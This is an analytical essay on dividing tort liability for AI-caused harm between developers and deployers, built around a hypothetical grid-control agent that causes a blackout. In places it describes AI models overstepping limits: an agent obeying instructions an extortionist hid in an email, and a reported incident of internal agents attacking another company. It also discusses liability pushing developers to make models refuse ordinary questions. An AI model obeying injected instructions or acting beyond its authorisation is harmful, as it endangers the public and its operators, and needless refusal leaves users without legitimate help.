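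Product liability has no separate row because its effect depends on the court's test for a defect. D's choice is much the same as under negligence if the court weighs risks against benefits, or as under strict liability if the court counts every dangerous malfunction as a defect.

Even if strict liability and negligence lead developers to take the same precautions, only strict liability compensates the victims of an unavoidable blackout.

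### Whether to release the model at all

A developer decides whether to release a model as well as which precautions to take. In an unpublished manuscript from July 2026 that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that negligence law concentrates on precautions and overlooks the decision to release. Some dangerous behaviour emerges in ways that nobody can yet predict or prevent. If no reasonable precaution would have stopped it, he says, a court has no grounds to find the developer negligent.

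Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law, because releasing the model can itself be negligent. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, a judge wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable. A developer that said so would invite punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish and deter.

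He is right about the doctrine, but Weil's concern still applies where release was reasonable. Suppose D earns $25 million a year from grid companies after paying for its precaution, and the remaining risk costs other people $30 million a year. Under negligence, D keeps selling to grid companies because it doesn't pay that cost. Under strict liability, it would have to pay, so it would lose $5 million a year and stop.

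Whether that would be a good result depends on benefits that D cannot charge for. If its model also saves the public more than $5 million a year, for instance through fewer ordinary power cuts, society is better off if D stays. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they do even though they receive only part of the benefit. A general-purpose technology is likely to produce many benefits that its maker cannot charge for.

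The objection also concerns which questions a model will answer. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used its model's accurate information about drug dosages for self-harm, it might train the model to refuse questions about dosages, even from a worried parent. Likewise, a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as the people who repair the flaws. A developer liable for every successful attack that used its model would have a reason to withhold the model from both groups.

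Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the grid example, a subsidy equal to the public benefit would lead D to make the right choice. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate such subsidies for all the uses of a general-purpose model. A general payment to the developer also would not change its reason to refuse particular requests, since each dangerous answer would still add to its expected liability.

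On everyday uses of AI, Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger. His objection is weaker against the ARCH Act, because a single misused answer about drug dosages does not kill 100 people. It still applies to tools that could help prevent or cause a disaster, such as those that find weaknesses in power networks. A legislature that chose strict liability for catastrophes would have to accept that developers might restrict some of these tools too much.

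### Punitive damages for disasters that no one could pay for

So far D has been able to pay in full. In the worst disasters no company could, and liability beyond everything a developer owns adds no deterrence. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in these disasters, including human extinction. He calls such risks uninsurable. He proposes collecting the money earlier, in smaller accidents that the developer can pay for. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes these smaller accidents as "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

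The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. A simplified formula shows how punitive damages could do this:

punitive damages = e × L ÷ q

Here L is the expected yearly loss from the uninsurable disaster, and q is the yearly probability of the smaller accident. The elasticity, e, measures how closely the two risks move together. If a precaution that makes the smaller accident 10% less likely also makes the disaster 5% less likely, e is 0.5.

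Suppose D's model carries a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss, L, is $100 million a year. Suppose also that, on average once every 50 years, the agent cuts off one town for an hour and does $10 million of damage. If e is 1, the punitive damages for that accident are $100 million divided by 1/50, or $5 billion. If e is 0.5, they are $2.5 billion. In that second case, a precaution that prevented a tenth of the small accidents would save D $5 million a year in expected punitive damages, which equals the reduction in the expected loss from the large disaster.

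Weil puts great weight on the elasticity because a developer might avoid punitive damages without making a large disaster less likely. For example, D could install equipment that restores a town's power within seconds, which would prevent the small accidents but leave the large risk unchanged. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk. This limit is sensible, but the court would have to know which precautions would have reduced both risks.

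The court would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If it puts the risk of the $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the award rises from $5 billion to $50 billion. AI experts' estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of ten. A legislature could assign the estimate to a specialised agency, but an agency able to estimate the risk could also regulate it directly.

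The proposal depends on having small accidents to punish. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability handles uninsurable risks badly if they are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first. A model that behaved well until it caused a disaster would never trigger the punitive damages. He also accepts that liability cannot easily hold a leading developer responsible for provoking its rivals into a race.

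The constitutional limit on punitive damages is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. An award of $5 billion for $10 million of damage is 500 times the compensation. State legislatures cannot override this limit, so the proposal would need the Court to treat payment for uninsurable risk differently from ordinary punishment. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that Weil's prescriptions are controversial, but attributes most objections to doubts about catastrophic risk or political feasibility.

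### Whether liability discourages developers from looking for danger

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best standard for tort law, but he calls after-the-fact liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Suppose an engineer at D proposes testing whether the agent would ever cut the power on its own. If the test reveals the danger, D can fix it, but victims can later use the results to prove that the model was capable of causing the blackout and that D knew. That knowledge may also expose D to punitive damages. A company that considers only its own interest may therefore decide not to run the test.

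Makers of drugs and cars face the same temptation, but regulators require them to test their products and report what they find. Frontier developers face far less regulation, and society depends on them to discover the dangers of their own models. Ramakrishnan adds that a company already facing a ruinous judgment may take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it.

Strict liability may remove the problem, because D pays whether or not it knew. Suppose a $1 million test shows D that it needs the $20 million precaution. D would gain by running the test, because the amount it expects to pay each year, including damages, would fall from $60 million to $51 million. Under negligence, D could avoid liability by not testing, unless a court found that failing to test was itself negligent.

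Ramakrishnan considers this at most a partial solution. Juries would still award higher damages against a developer that knew of the danger, and strict liability makes evidence of causation more damaging to the defendant. He gives the example of a developer that lets anyone download its model. If criminals use a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which model the criminals used. If the developer had run the model on its own servers, its logs might have shown this. The developer therefore benefits from the riskier kind of release under both strict liability and negligence, but under negligence a jury may at least count that choice as carelessness.

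This objection is stronger for anonymous cyberattacks than for the blackout, because U would know whose model ran its network and D could hardly hide its part. But Weil's punitive damages would make the problem worse. The size of the award depends on the probability of a larger disaster, and the best evidence of that probability may be D's own tests, so a high internal estimate could cost D billions of dollars after the first small accident.

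Legislators could try to reverse the incentive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose the harm they cause or to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if their company had not used independent evaluators or had skipped a safety measure that a comparable developer used. He doubts these changes would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

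Ramakrishnan has changed his view. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool. He now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. Weil's view has changed much less. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a February talk still describes liability as "the central pillar of AI governance" in his framework, with insurance requirements that increase as models become more dangerous.

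Ramakrishnan wants to keep tort law as a backstop in case regulators lack expertise or fall under the industry's influence, so his criticism does not support a liability shield. A shield could in principle give developers a reason to accept the independent checks he wants, which is the aim of Ball's proposal. SB 3444 would not secure those checks, because a developer only has to state in its protocol "whether and how" it will use outside evaluators, and it could still have immunity if it used none.

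## Dividing liability between developer and deployer

So far the victims have sued only D. In practice they would also sue U, and each company would blame the other, since U's agent opened the breakers but D trained the model inside it. The victims have some basis in existing law for claims against both. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a companion to the summary of tort law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so U can't disclaim responsibility for what its agent did. The victims might argue that D failed to warn U about the risks of letting the model act alone. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects such claims and thinks courts may also examine how carefully a company chose its AI vendor.

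The division of the loss affects how likely the blackout is, as well as who pays for it.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The usual economic test puts liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". The test works well when only one party can do anything to prevent the harm. For example, if a lift falls because of a bad weld, the manufacturer could have inspected the weld, unlike the passengers.

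When D and U can both take precautions, the test's result depends on whether it compares loss avoided per dollar or total net gain. Each dollar spent on U's precaution avoids about $1.71 of expected loss, compared with $1.50 for D's. But D's precaution produces a net gain of $10 million a year, compared with $5 million for U's. Picking only one company would also miss the best outcome, in which both take precautions.

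Dividing the loss between them can be worse than making one of them bear it all. Suppose both companies could pay in full, and a court holds both strictly liable and makes each pay half. D's precaution still costs $20 million but saves D only $15 million a year in expected damages. U's precaution would cost $7 million and save U $6 million. So neither company takes its precaution, and the yearly cost to society stays at $60 million.

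No other fixed split gets both of them to act. D's precaution pays for itself only if D bears more than two-thirds of the loss (20/30), and U's only if U bears more than 58% (7/12). Those shares add up to 125% of the loss. A split can work if precautions are cheap enough. If they cost D $10 million and U $4 million, for example, splitting the loss equally would be enough. But a legislature has to write the rule without knowing those costs.

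A duty of care on each company avoids the problem, because either one can be made to pay the whole loss. If U has been careful and D has not, D pays an expected $48 million a year, so it would rather spend $20 million on care. If D has been careful and U has not, U pays an expected $30 million and would rather spend $7 million on care. If both were careless and split the $60 million equally, each would still save money by switching to care.

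| Rule, both companies solvent | Does D act? | Does U act? | Yearly cost to society | Expected yearly loss that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, all on D | Yes | No | $50 million | $0 |
| Strict liability, all on U | No | Yes | $55 million | $0 |
| Strict liability, half each | No | No | $60 million | $0 |
| Strict liability in proportion to the risk each could remove (71% D, 29% U) | Yes | No | $50 million | $0 |
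| Duty of care on each | Yes | Yes | $45 million | $18 million |
| Strict liability on D, but U pays if it was careless | Yes | Yes | $45 million | $0 |

The best rule seems to be that the developer pays for any blackout that happens even though the deployer was careful. Victims are then compensated, and the deployer still has a reason to take its own precautions.

These results assume that courts can always tell whether a company was careful. When U takes its precaution, D's expected liability under a duty of care is $48 million instead of $60 million. D will then spend its $20 million only if victims can prove a breach in more than 42% of cases, while U will spend its $7 million if they can prove one in more than 23%. U's breach is probably also easier to prove. If its precaution was to have an engineer approve any command that would cut off more than one district, the victims only need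 to show that no engineer approved the command.

### All of it on the developers

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act puts strict liability on the "chain of development", meaning every frontier developer whose work on the model, or on an earlier model it descends from, contributed to the harm. If one laboratory trained a base model and another made it more capable, both are in the chain. Their liability is joint and several, so victims can collect the whole loss from any one of them. A developer that has paid can then recover shares from the others according to how much each contributed.

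Besides deployers, the act exempts integrators, resellers, cloud providers, suppliers of data and software tools, and ordinary users. A company loses the exemption if the same managers control both it and the developer, so D couldn't avoid liability by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary. But an integrator that retrained D's model badly and made it dangerous would owe nothing under the act, unless it had ever carried out a training run above the compute threshold.

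In the blackout, the act comes close to the best rule in the table. The victims could sue U for negligence, but they have no reason to if D can pay in full, so U will skip its precaution. D would have a reason to seek repayment from U, but the act lets a developer recover shares only from other developers, so D would have to rely on the state's general rules for sharing a loss between defendants. A state could fix this with one sentence allowing a developer that has paid to recover from a deployer that failed to take reasonable care. If D has taken its precaution and U has not, the expected loss is $30 million a year, so making U repay only a quarter of it, or $7.5 million, would be enough to make U's $7 million precaution worthwhile.

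According to the act's findings, deployers have "limited ability to test or safeguard the underlying models". That is true of a dentist who puts a chatbot on her website, but it is less convincing for a grid company with its own engineers and control room.

The Future of Life Institute has also published a rival model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which treats deployers quite differently. Developers, distributors and deployers would all be jointly and severally liable if a defective model caused harm and their own conduct was a proximate cause, meaning one closely enough connected to the harm for the law to count it. A court would then divide the loss among them according to what each contributed, how close each was to the harm, and what each knew about the model's risks. D's knowledge of those risks would usually increase its share.

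How well this works depends on how courts apply the factors. If U's share depends only on whether it ran the agent, taking care does not reduce the share, and the problem of the fixed split returns. If taking care sharply reduces U's share, the rule works much like a duty of care. The bill allows either reading, so a drafter who wants both companies to act should list reasonable care among the factors.

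### Deployers that change or misuse the model

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* places liability primarily on the developer, but it also holds a deployer liable as a developer when it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it in a way that causes the harm. A modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it, and it changes the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use. A change that only makes the system safer doesn't count as substantial.

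A deployer that has done neither can ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment. If the victims can't recover damages from the developer because it is insolvent or abroad, the deployer may be held liable in its place. A small business therefore has a reason to ask who developed a cheap model from an unfamiliar supplier.

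U could probably get out of the case. If D sold its model for running power networks, U used it as intended and didn't modify it. U was careless to let the agent cut off whole districts without asking anyone, but carelessness isn't intentional misuse. The victims could still sue U for negligence in a state court, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict. But the bill itself gives U no reason to spend $7 million as long as D can pay. If D could pay only part of the damages, U would have to stay in the case, but the bill doesn't make clear what U would owe.

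When the senators introduced the bill, Josh Hawley, one of its sponsors, compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, FedScoop reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. The comparison suits the chatbot cases that prompted the bill, because nobody expects a child to inspect a toy. But it is reasonable to expect more care from a company that gives an agent control of a power network.

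The rule for cases where both are at fault is ambiguous. It makes each party "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole loss, but liability for a portion covers only the harm that party caused. A court could read the clause either way, and the difference could be worth billions of dollars to victims of a $60 billion disaster.

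Other drafts have copied this approach. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that treats deployers as developers if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, does the same and reduces a deployer's damages by the share of the harm that the developer's violations caused.

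The Illinois bill contains two mistakes. It joins its three grounds for suing a developer (careless design, inadequate warnings and a broken warranty) with "and", so read literally it requires a plaintiff to prove all of them. It also excludes any business with fewer than 10,000 users of its product from being a deployer, presumably to spare small firms. But it defines "product" as the AI system, and only a few dozen people in U's control room use the agent, so U might not count as a deployer even though it supplies power to a whole region.

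### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the only one of these texts that is already law. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product whether or not it was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

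The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles whether software is a product, a question that still divides American courts. In the pre-signature text, recital 13, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the act, classifies software as a product even if customers reach it only through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the directive would cover an agent that opens the wrong breaker but not an e-book with bad advice on wiring.

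If the blackout happened in Europe, U would be the manufacturer of the agent, because a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. D would be the maker of a component. Both are liable if D's model was defective and made the agent defective, and the victims can recover full damages from either one. D can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in U's design of the agent or in U's instructions to D. In the malfunction version, D would probably argue that a sensible design wouldn't let one faulty sensor trigger a regional shutdown.

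A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original maker's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. The change must go beyond what the original maker foresaw in its risk assessment and must create a new hazard or increase the danger. The modifier can still escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it didn't change. The original maker remains responsible for defects caused by its own software updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety, as long as it can supply updates. D can do so if it runs the model on its own servers.

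When one company has paid the victims, national law determines how much it can recover from the other. This matters because both companies are liable without fault. If a national court divided the loss equally, it would recreate the split under which neither D nor U acts, whereas dividing it by fault would give both a reason to take care.

Many of the losses from a blackout also fall outside the directive. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for work or data used for work. The family of someone who froze to death could recover, as could a household whose pipes burst. Like American negligence law in most cases, the directive excludes purely economic loss. If most of the $60 billion is lost production, D's expected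 liability under the directive alone may be far less than the two-thirds it must bear for its precaution to pay for itself. Businesses can still bring claims under other national rules, including negligence.

### A separate duty for each

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed another division. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both developers and operators (roughly, deployers) of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 1 October 2026).

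According to MeriTalk, a developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack but failed to build in reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either one.

The structure resembles the two-party model, where a duty of care on each company works well, but the operator's duty looks weaker. A developer can be liable for overlooking something it should have noticed, while a merely careless operator might not be liable. It is also unclear whose recklessness counts, since a program has no state of mind in the ordinary legal sense. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which Hawley described users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". The statute should likewise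 specify that the user's recklessness counts, because a court could look for it there.

The bill has no casualty threshold, so it would cover small intrusions as well as catastrophes, but only those that involve hacking. In the malfunction version of the blackout, the agent only opened breakers that U had authorised it to control, so neither company would owe anything under the bill. In the version where the agent used a stolen password, D's safeguards would be the main issue.

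| | ARCH Act | AI LEAD Act | EU directive | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Model bill | Federal bill, 2025 | Law, for products marketed after 8 December 2026 | Federal bill, October 2026 |
| When the developer is liable | Its model caused a catastrophic harm | Careless design or warnings, broken warranty, or a defective product | Its product or component was defective | It lacked reasonable safeguards and had reason to know the agent could hack |
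| When the deployer is liable | Never under the act | It substantially modified or intentionally misused the system, or victims can't reach the developer | It made the final product or substantially modified it | It knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage |
| Careless U in the malfunction, if D can pay | Owes nothing under the act | Can get out of the case | Liable if the agent was defective | Not covered |

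### Moving the loss by contract

Whatever the statute provides, D and U also have a contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term doesn't bind the victims, who never agreed to it, but it can determine which company ultimately bears the loss. A developer can go further and require an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover whatever the developer has to pay.

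An indemnity from U to D would undo most of the effect of the ARCH Act. The victims would sue D, U would reimburse D, and U would take its precaution while D skipped its own. The yearly cost to society would rise from $50 million to $55 million.

A respectable argument for leaving U and D to bargain is that two well-informed companies would agree on worthwhile precautions wherever the law first put the loss. If U had to pay for everything, it should be willing to give D up to $30 million a year to take a precaution that costs D only $20 million. But U can't easily check whether D has kept its side of the deal, because D holds its own tests, training data and internal reports. D can more easily check on U, at least if the model runs on D's servers and D can see which commands the agent sends.

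That supports banning indemnities in the developer's favour, as both of the Future of Life Institute's bills do, but not banning every term about safety. D should still be able to give U a discount for having an engineer approve large shutdowns, since that precaution saves D up to $12 million a year and costs U $7 million.

But the ARCH Act's wording is too broad. It voids any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify or defend a developer for liability under the act. An insurance policy is such a contract, so read literally the clause would void D's liability insurance. The institute's product liability bill avoids this by voiding only indemnities from people in the model's value chain, a group that includes U but not an insurer. A state that prefers the ARCH Act should replace its clause with the one from the product liability bill.

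The AI LEAD Act voids contract terms that "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability. An indemnity may still be allowed, because it leaves the developer fully liable and requires someone else to pay. The EU directive forbids contracts that limit what the victim can claim, but largely leaves the division of compensation among companies to national law.

### When a criminal causes the harm

Suppose an extortionist hides instructions in an email, and U's agent follows them and cuts the power. The extortionist is the cheapest cost avoider under the economic test, since he could have prevented the harm at no cost by not attempting extortion. But the threat of damages is unlikely to influence him, so the test is only useful for choosing between D and U.

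D would say it shouldn't have to answer for someone else's crime. Nobody sues the maker of a kitchen knife after a stabbing. The criminal made a choice, and punishing him is the state's job. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) takes a similar position. It recommends that Congress not allow states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

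How much protection this would give depends on what "penalize" means. The word clearly covers fines, but it may or may not cover damages, which compensate victims rather than punish anyone. The law firm Proskauer (2026) calls the proposal a liability shield but notes that it is written as a limit on penalties under state law. The document containing the proposal would also let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, and negligence law is generally applicable. The text therefore supports a ban on special state penalties for other people's crimes more strongly than it supports immunity from ordinary negligence suits. The document also warns against "open-ended liability", but in the part about protecting children, so it would be wrong to quote the phrase as a position on catastrophes.

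The ARCH Act would be more vulnerable, because its strict liability rule applies only to frontier developers and so is not a general law. The framework also says that states should not regulate AI development at all. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected the day the White House published the framework. In *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), EPIC's director says that the framework puts corporate interests ahead of the public's. Republicans are also divided. Alston & Bird lists developers' liability among the points where Blackburn's draft, released two days before the framework, differs from the White House's position.

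The best reply to the comparison with knives is that a developer knows more and can do more than a knife maker. The findings of the Frontier AI Product Liability Act describe developers as having "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, test results and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. A developer that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and train the model to ignore instructions hidden in emails, whereas a knife maker can't see what its customers are cutting. Courts already reason this way about landlords, whom they have held liable for assaults that other people committed in hallways the landlords had failed to secure.

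The finding comes from an advocacy group arguing for its own bill, and it is one-sided. The developer knows more about the model, but the deployer knows more about the network, such as which breakers feed the hospitals and which emails the agent can read. The argument from knowledge and control therefore supports imposing a duty on both.

A shield for crimes could also weaken precautions against accidents. Suppose D is strictly liable except for attacks by criminals, which cause 40% of the loss that its precaution would prevent. The precaution then saves D $18 million a year in damages instead of $30 million. Since it costs $20 million, D drops it, and both accidents and attacks become more likely. With these numbers, D drops the precaution whenever crime causes more than a third of the loss it would prevent.

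A more moderate rule would hold the developer liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable crimes, but not for the crimes themselves. The Hawley-Murphy bill does this for hacking. The AI LEAD Act covers systems that are dangerous when misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the EU directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. Courts must also consider the applicable cybersecurity rules when deciding whether a product was defective. If the extortionist succeeded only because the agent obeyed any email it read, neither D nor U could avoid liability by blaming him.

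### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and alter it, for instance by removing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that publishes the weights can't monitor later use or take the model back, so nearly all the precautions it can take come before release.

Under the ARCH Act, a developer that releases weights is strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or any model derived from it. The institute's text does not explain the five-year limit. A plausible reason is that by then the model will be far behind the leading ones, and criminals will have many others to choose from.

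The five-year clause may not work as intended. The act's general rule makes a developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm its model causes, foreseeable or not, with no cut-off date, and the chain of development expressly includes a developer that released weights. If the general rule applies to open models as well, the five-year clause adds nothing. If only the five-year clause applies, a developer that releases its weights faces lighter liability than one that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can still intervene. A drafter has to specify which rule governs, and it is hard to see why the riskier kind of release should carry lighter liability.

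The company that removes the safeguards may also escape liability. It has no obligations under the ARCH Act unless it is itself a frontier developer. Under the AI LEAD Act, a modification isn't substantial if the original developer could reasonably have anticipated it, and developers can now reasonably expect someone to strip the safeguards from an open model. The original developer would therefore usually remain liable, while whoever removed the safeguards would be liable only for intentional misuse. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act explicitly excludes from its definition of "substantial alteration" any change that the developer knew or should have known the release would enable.

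Europe is more lenient, because the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If U builds such a model into its agent, U is liable for the model's defects and the original developer is not. Courts will have to decide whether a large company that publishes weights for free is acting commercially. The recitals treat supply in exchange for money or personal data as commercial, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility, but a laboratory might instead give away weights to attract customers to its paid services. Some licences also restrict what users may do with a model, so courts will have to decide whether such models count as open-source software at all.

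Few companies would publish model weights if strict liability made them insure every stranger's use of them. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that they improve transparency and help defenders. The report also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models are more likely to do the reverse. Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. If the public benefits are as large as the signatories claim, a duty to test for dangerous capabilities before release would preserve more of them than strict liability would. However, it would leave victims uncompensated when a carefully tested model still contributed to a disaster.

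### A developer testing its own model

When the developer is also the deployer, one company trains the model and controls the model's access to other systems. Under strict liability, that company bears the whole loss however the statute divides it, so it would spend $27 million on both precautions to avoid $42 million in expected damages.

When a developer deploys its own model, the difficulty is whether anyone harmed by it has a claim. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and Hugging Face had not bought the model that attacked it. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, and OpenAI has said that a model it used only internally was mainly responsible.

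Rules built around sales fit such cases badly. The AI LEAD Act counts a company that designs a system for its own use as a developer, so its sponsors apparently meant to include internal models. But a plaintiff who challenges the design has to show what was wrong with it "at the time of sale or distribution", and a model still being tested may never have been sold or distributed. The EU directive covers products that a company makes for its own use, but only once the company uses them commercially within the Union, and Hugging Face couldn't sue under it because it isn't a natural person. The ARCH Act covers development and training as well as release, but its threshold would exclude an attack on this scale.

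Computer crime law is a more natural fit, and the federal hacking statute already lets private parties sue over losses of at least $5,000. But it generally requires intent, which Dickinson Wright points out is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over its agents' conduct under California's computer access law, and OpenAI is contesting the case. The Hawley-Murphy bill would replace the intent requirement with a test of whether the developer had reason to know what its agents could do. OpenAI has since published a technical report on the attack, so it would struggle to deny having reason to know if a similar attack occurred.

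## Making sure the damages can be paid

The comparison of ways to divide the loss assumed that D and U could pay whatever a court ordered. In the blackout they can't, because D can raise only $30 billion and U only $3 billion against a loss of $60 billion. The shortfall leaves victims without full compensation and gives both companies less reason to take care beforehand.

### Why a company that cannot pay takes less care

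A defendant that cannot pay the full damages is called judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a defendant treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the judgment is for $30,000 or $100,000. For the same reason, a utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on its safety.

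Suppose the most D can pay is A, which is less than $60 billion. Without its precaution, D has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing A. The precaution costs $20 million a year and halves that chance.

- Under strict liability, D takes the precaution if A ÷ 1,000 is more than $20 million + A ÷ 2,000. A must therefore be more than $40 billion.
- Under negligence, a careful D owes nothing, so D takes the precaution if A ÷ 1,000 is more than $20 million. A must be more than $20 billion.

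With $30 billion, D falls between the two. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $30 million a year without the precaution and $35 million with it, so it skips the precaution. Under negligence, it expects to pay $30 million without the precaution and $20 million with it, so it takes the precaution. The decisions differ because taking care frees a company from liability under negligence, but only makes it less likely to have to pay damages under strict liability.

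| | Developer D | Grid company U |
|---|---|---|
| Assets needed for the precaution to pay under strict liability | $40 billion | $35 billion |
| Assets needed under negligence | $20 billion | $7 billion |
| Actual assets | $30 billion | $3 billion |

Neither rule gives U enough reason to take precautions, because it expects to lose at most $3 million a year and would have to spend $7 million to reduce that. The best rule in the previous section, strict liability for D with U paying if it was careless, therefore fails here, and both companies skip their precautions.

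The figures for negligence assume that courts detect every breach, but with $30 billion at stake, D takes the precaution as long as victims can prove a breach in more than two cases in three. If D could pay the whole loss, more than one in three would be enough. The figures also assume that a careless D is liable for the whole blackout. If courts made it pay only for the half of blackouts that the precaution would have prevented, D would need to have $40 billion at stake before the precaution was worth taking, the same as under strict liability. The calculation also assumes that D cares only about its average cost, that bankruptcy costs it no future profits, and that the victims sue one company at a time.

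Economists still disagree about the ranking. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, find that negligence may lead to less care than strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the same when care costs money rather than effort. A company that spends money on care has less left to lose in bankruptcy, so its victims in effect pay for part of that care. This hardly matters for D, because the precaution would be only about $10,000 a year cheaper if the $20 million came out of what the victims would otherwise collect.

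Strict liability still pays the victims more if the power goes out despite D's care: $30 billion instead of nothing.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

One remedy is to require D to buy liability insurance. D wouldn't buy enough by choice, because half of a fair premium for $60 billion of cover would go toward losses that D couldn't have paid itself. Under a negligence rule, a company that plans to be careful has even less reason to buy insurance.

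Suppose the law requires D to carry $20 billion of cover on top of its own $30 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the loss it expects. The premium is $20 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it. Including the premium, the damages D expects to pay itself and any spending on the precaution, D's yearly cost is $50 million without the precaution and $45 million with it, so D takes the precaution. Any extra cover above $10 billion would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile for D.

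This works only if the insurer can tell whether D took the precaution. If it can't, it must charge the same premium either way, and taking the precaution saves D only the $15 million in damages it would pay from its own assets, which is less than the precaution costs. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance can even weaken a company's incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe care. The insured company has less of its own money at stake, both because the insurer covers part of the loss and because the premium uses up some of the company's assets.

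A minimum capital requirement avoids that problem. The state lets a company into the market only if it has enough assets to lose. But the rule shuts out companies whose work would do more good than harm, so Shavell finds that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. If D could raise about $10 billion more, a $40 billion minimum would make it take its precaution under strict liability. But that minimum would exclude U and most other companies that might want to run an agent on a power network.

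The case for exclusion is stronger when precautions reduce the size of a disaster rather than its probability. Suppose D could limit the blackout's cost to $40 billion. It would still lose its entire $30 billion, so it would save nothing in damages. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, by Kim and Koh, shows that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties can be the best policy in such cases.

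### How the United States covers nuclear accidents

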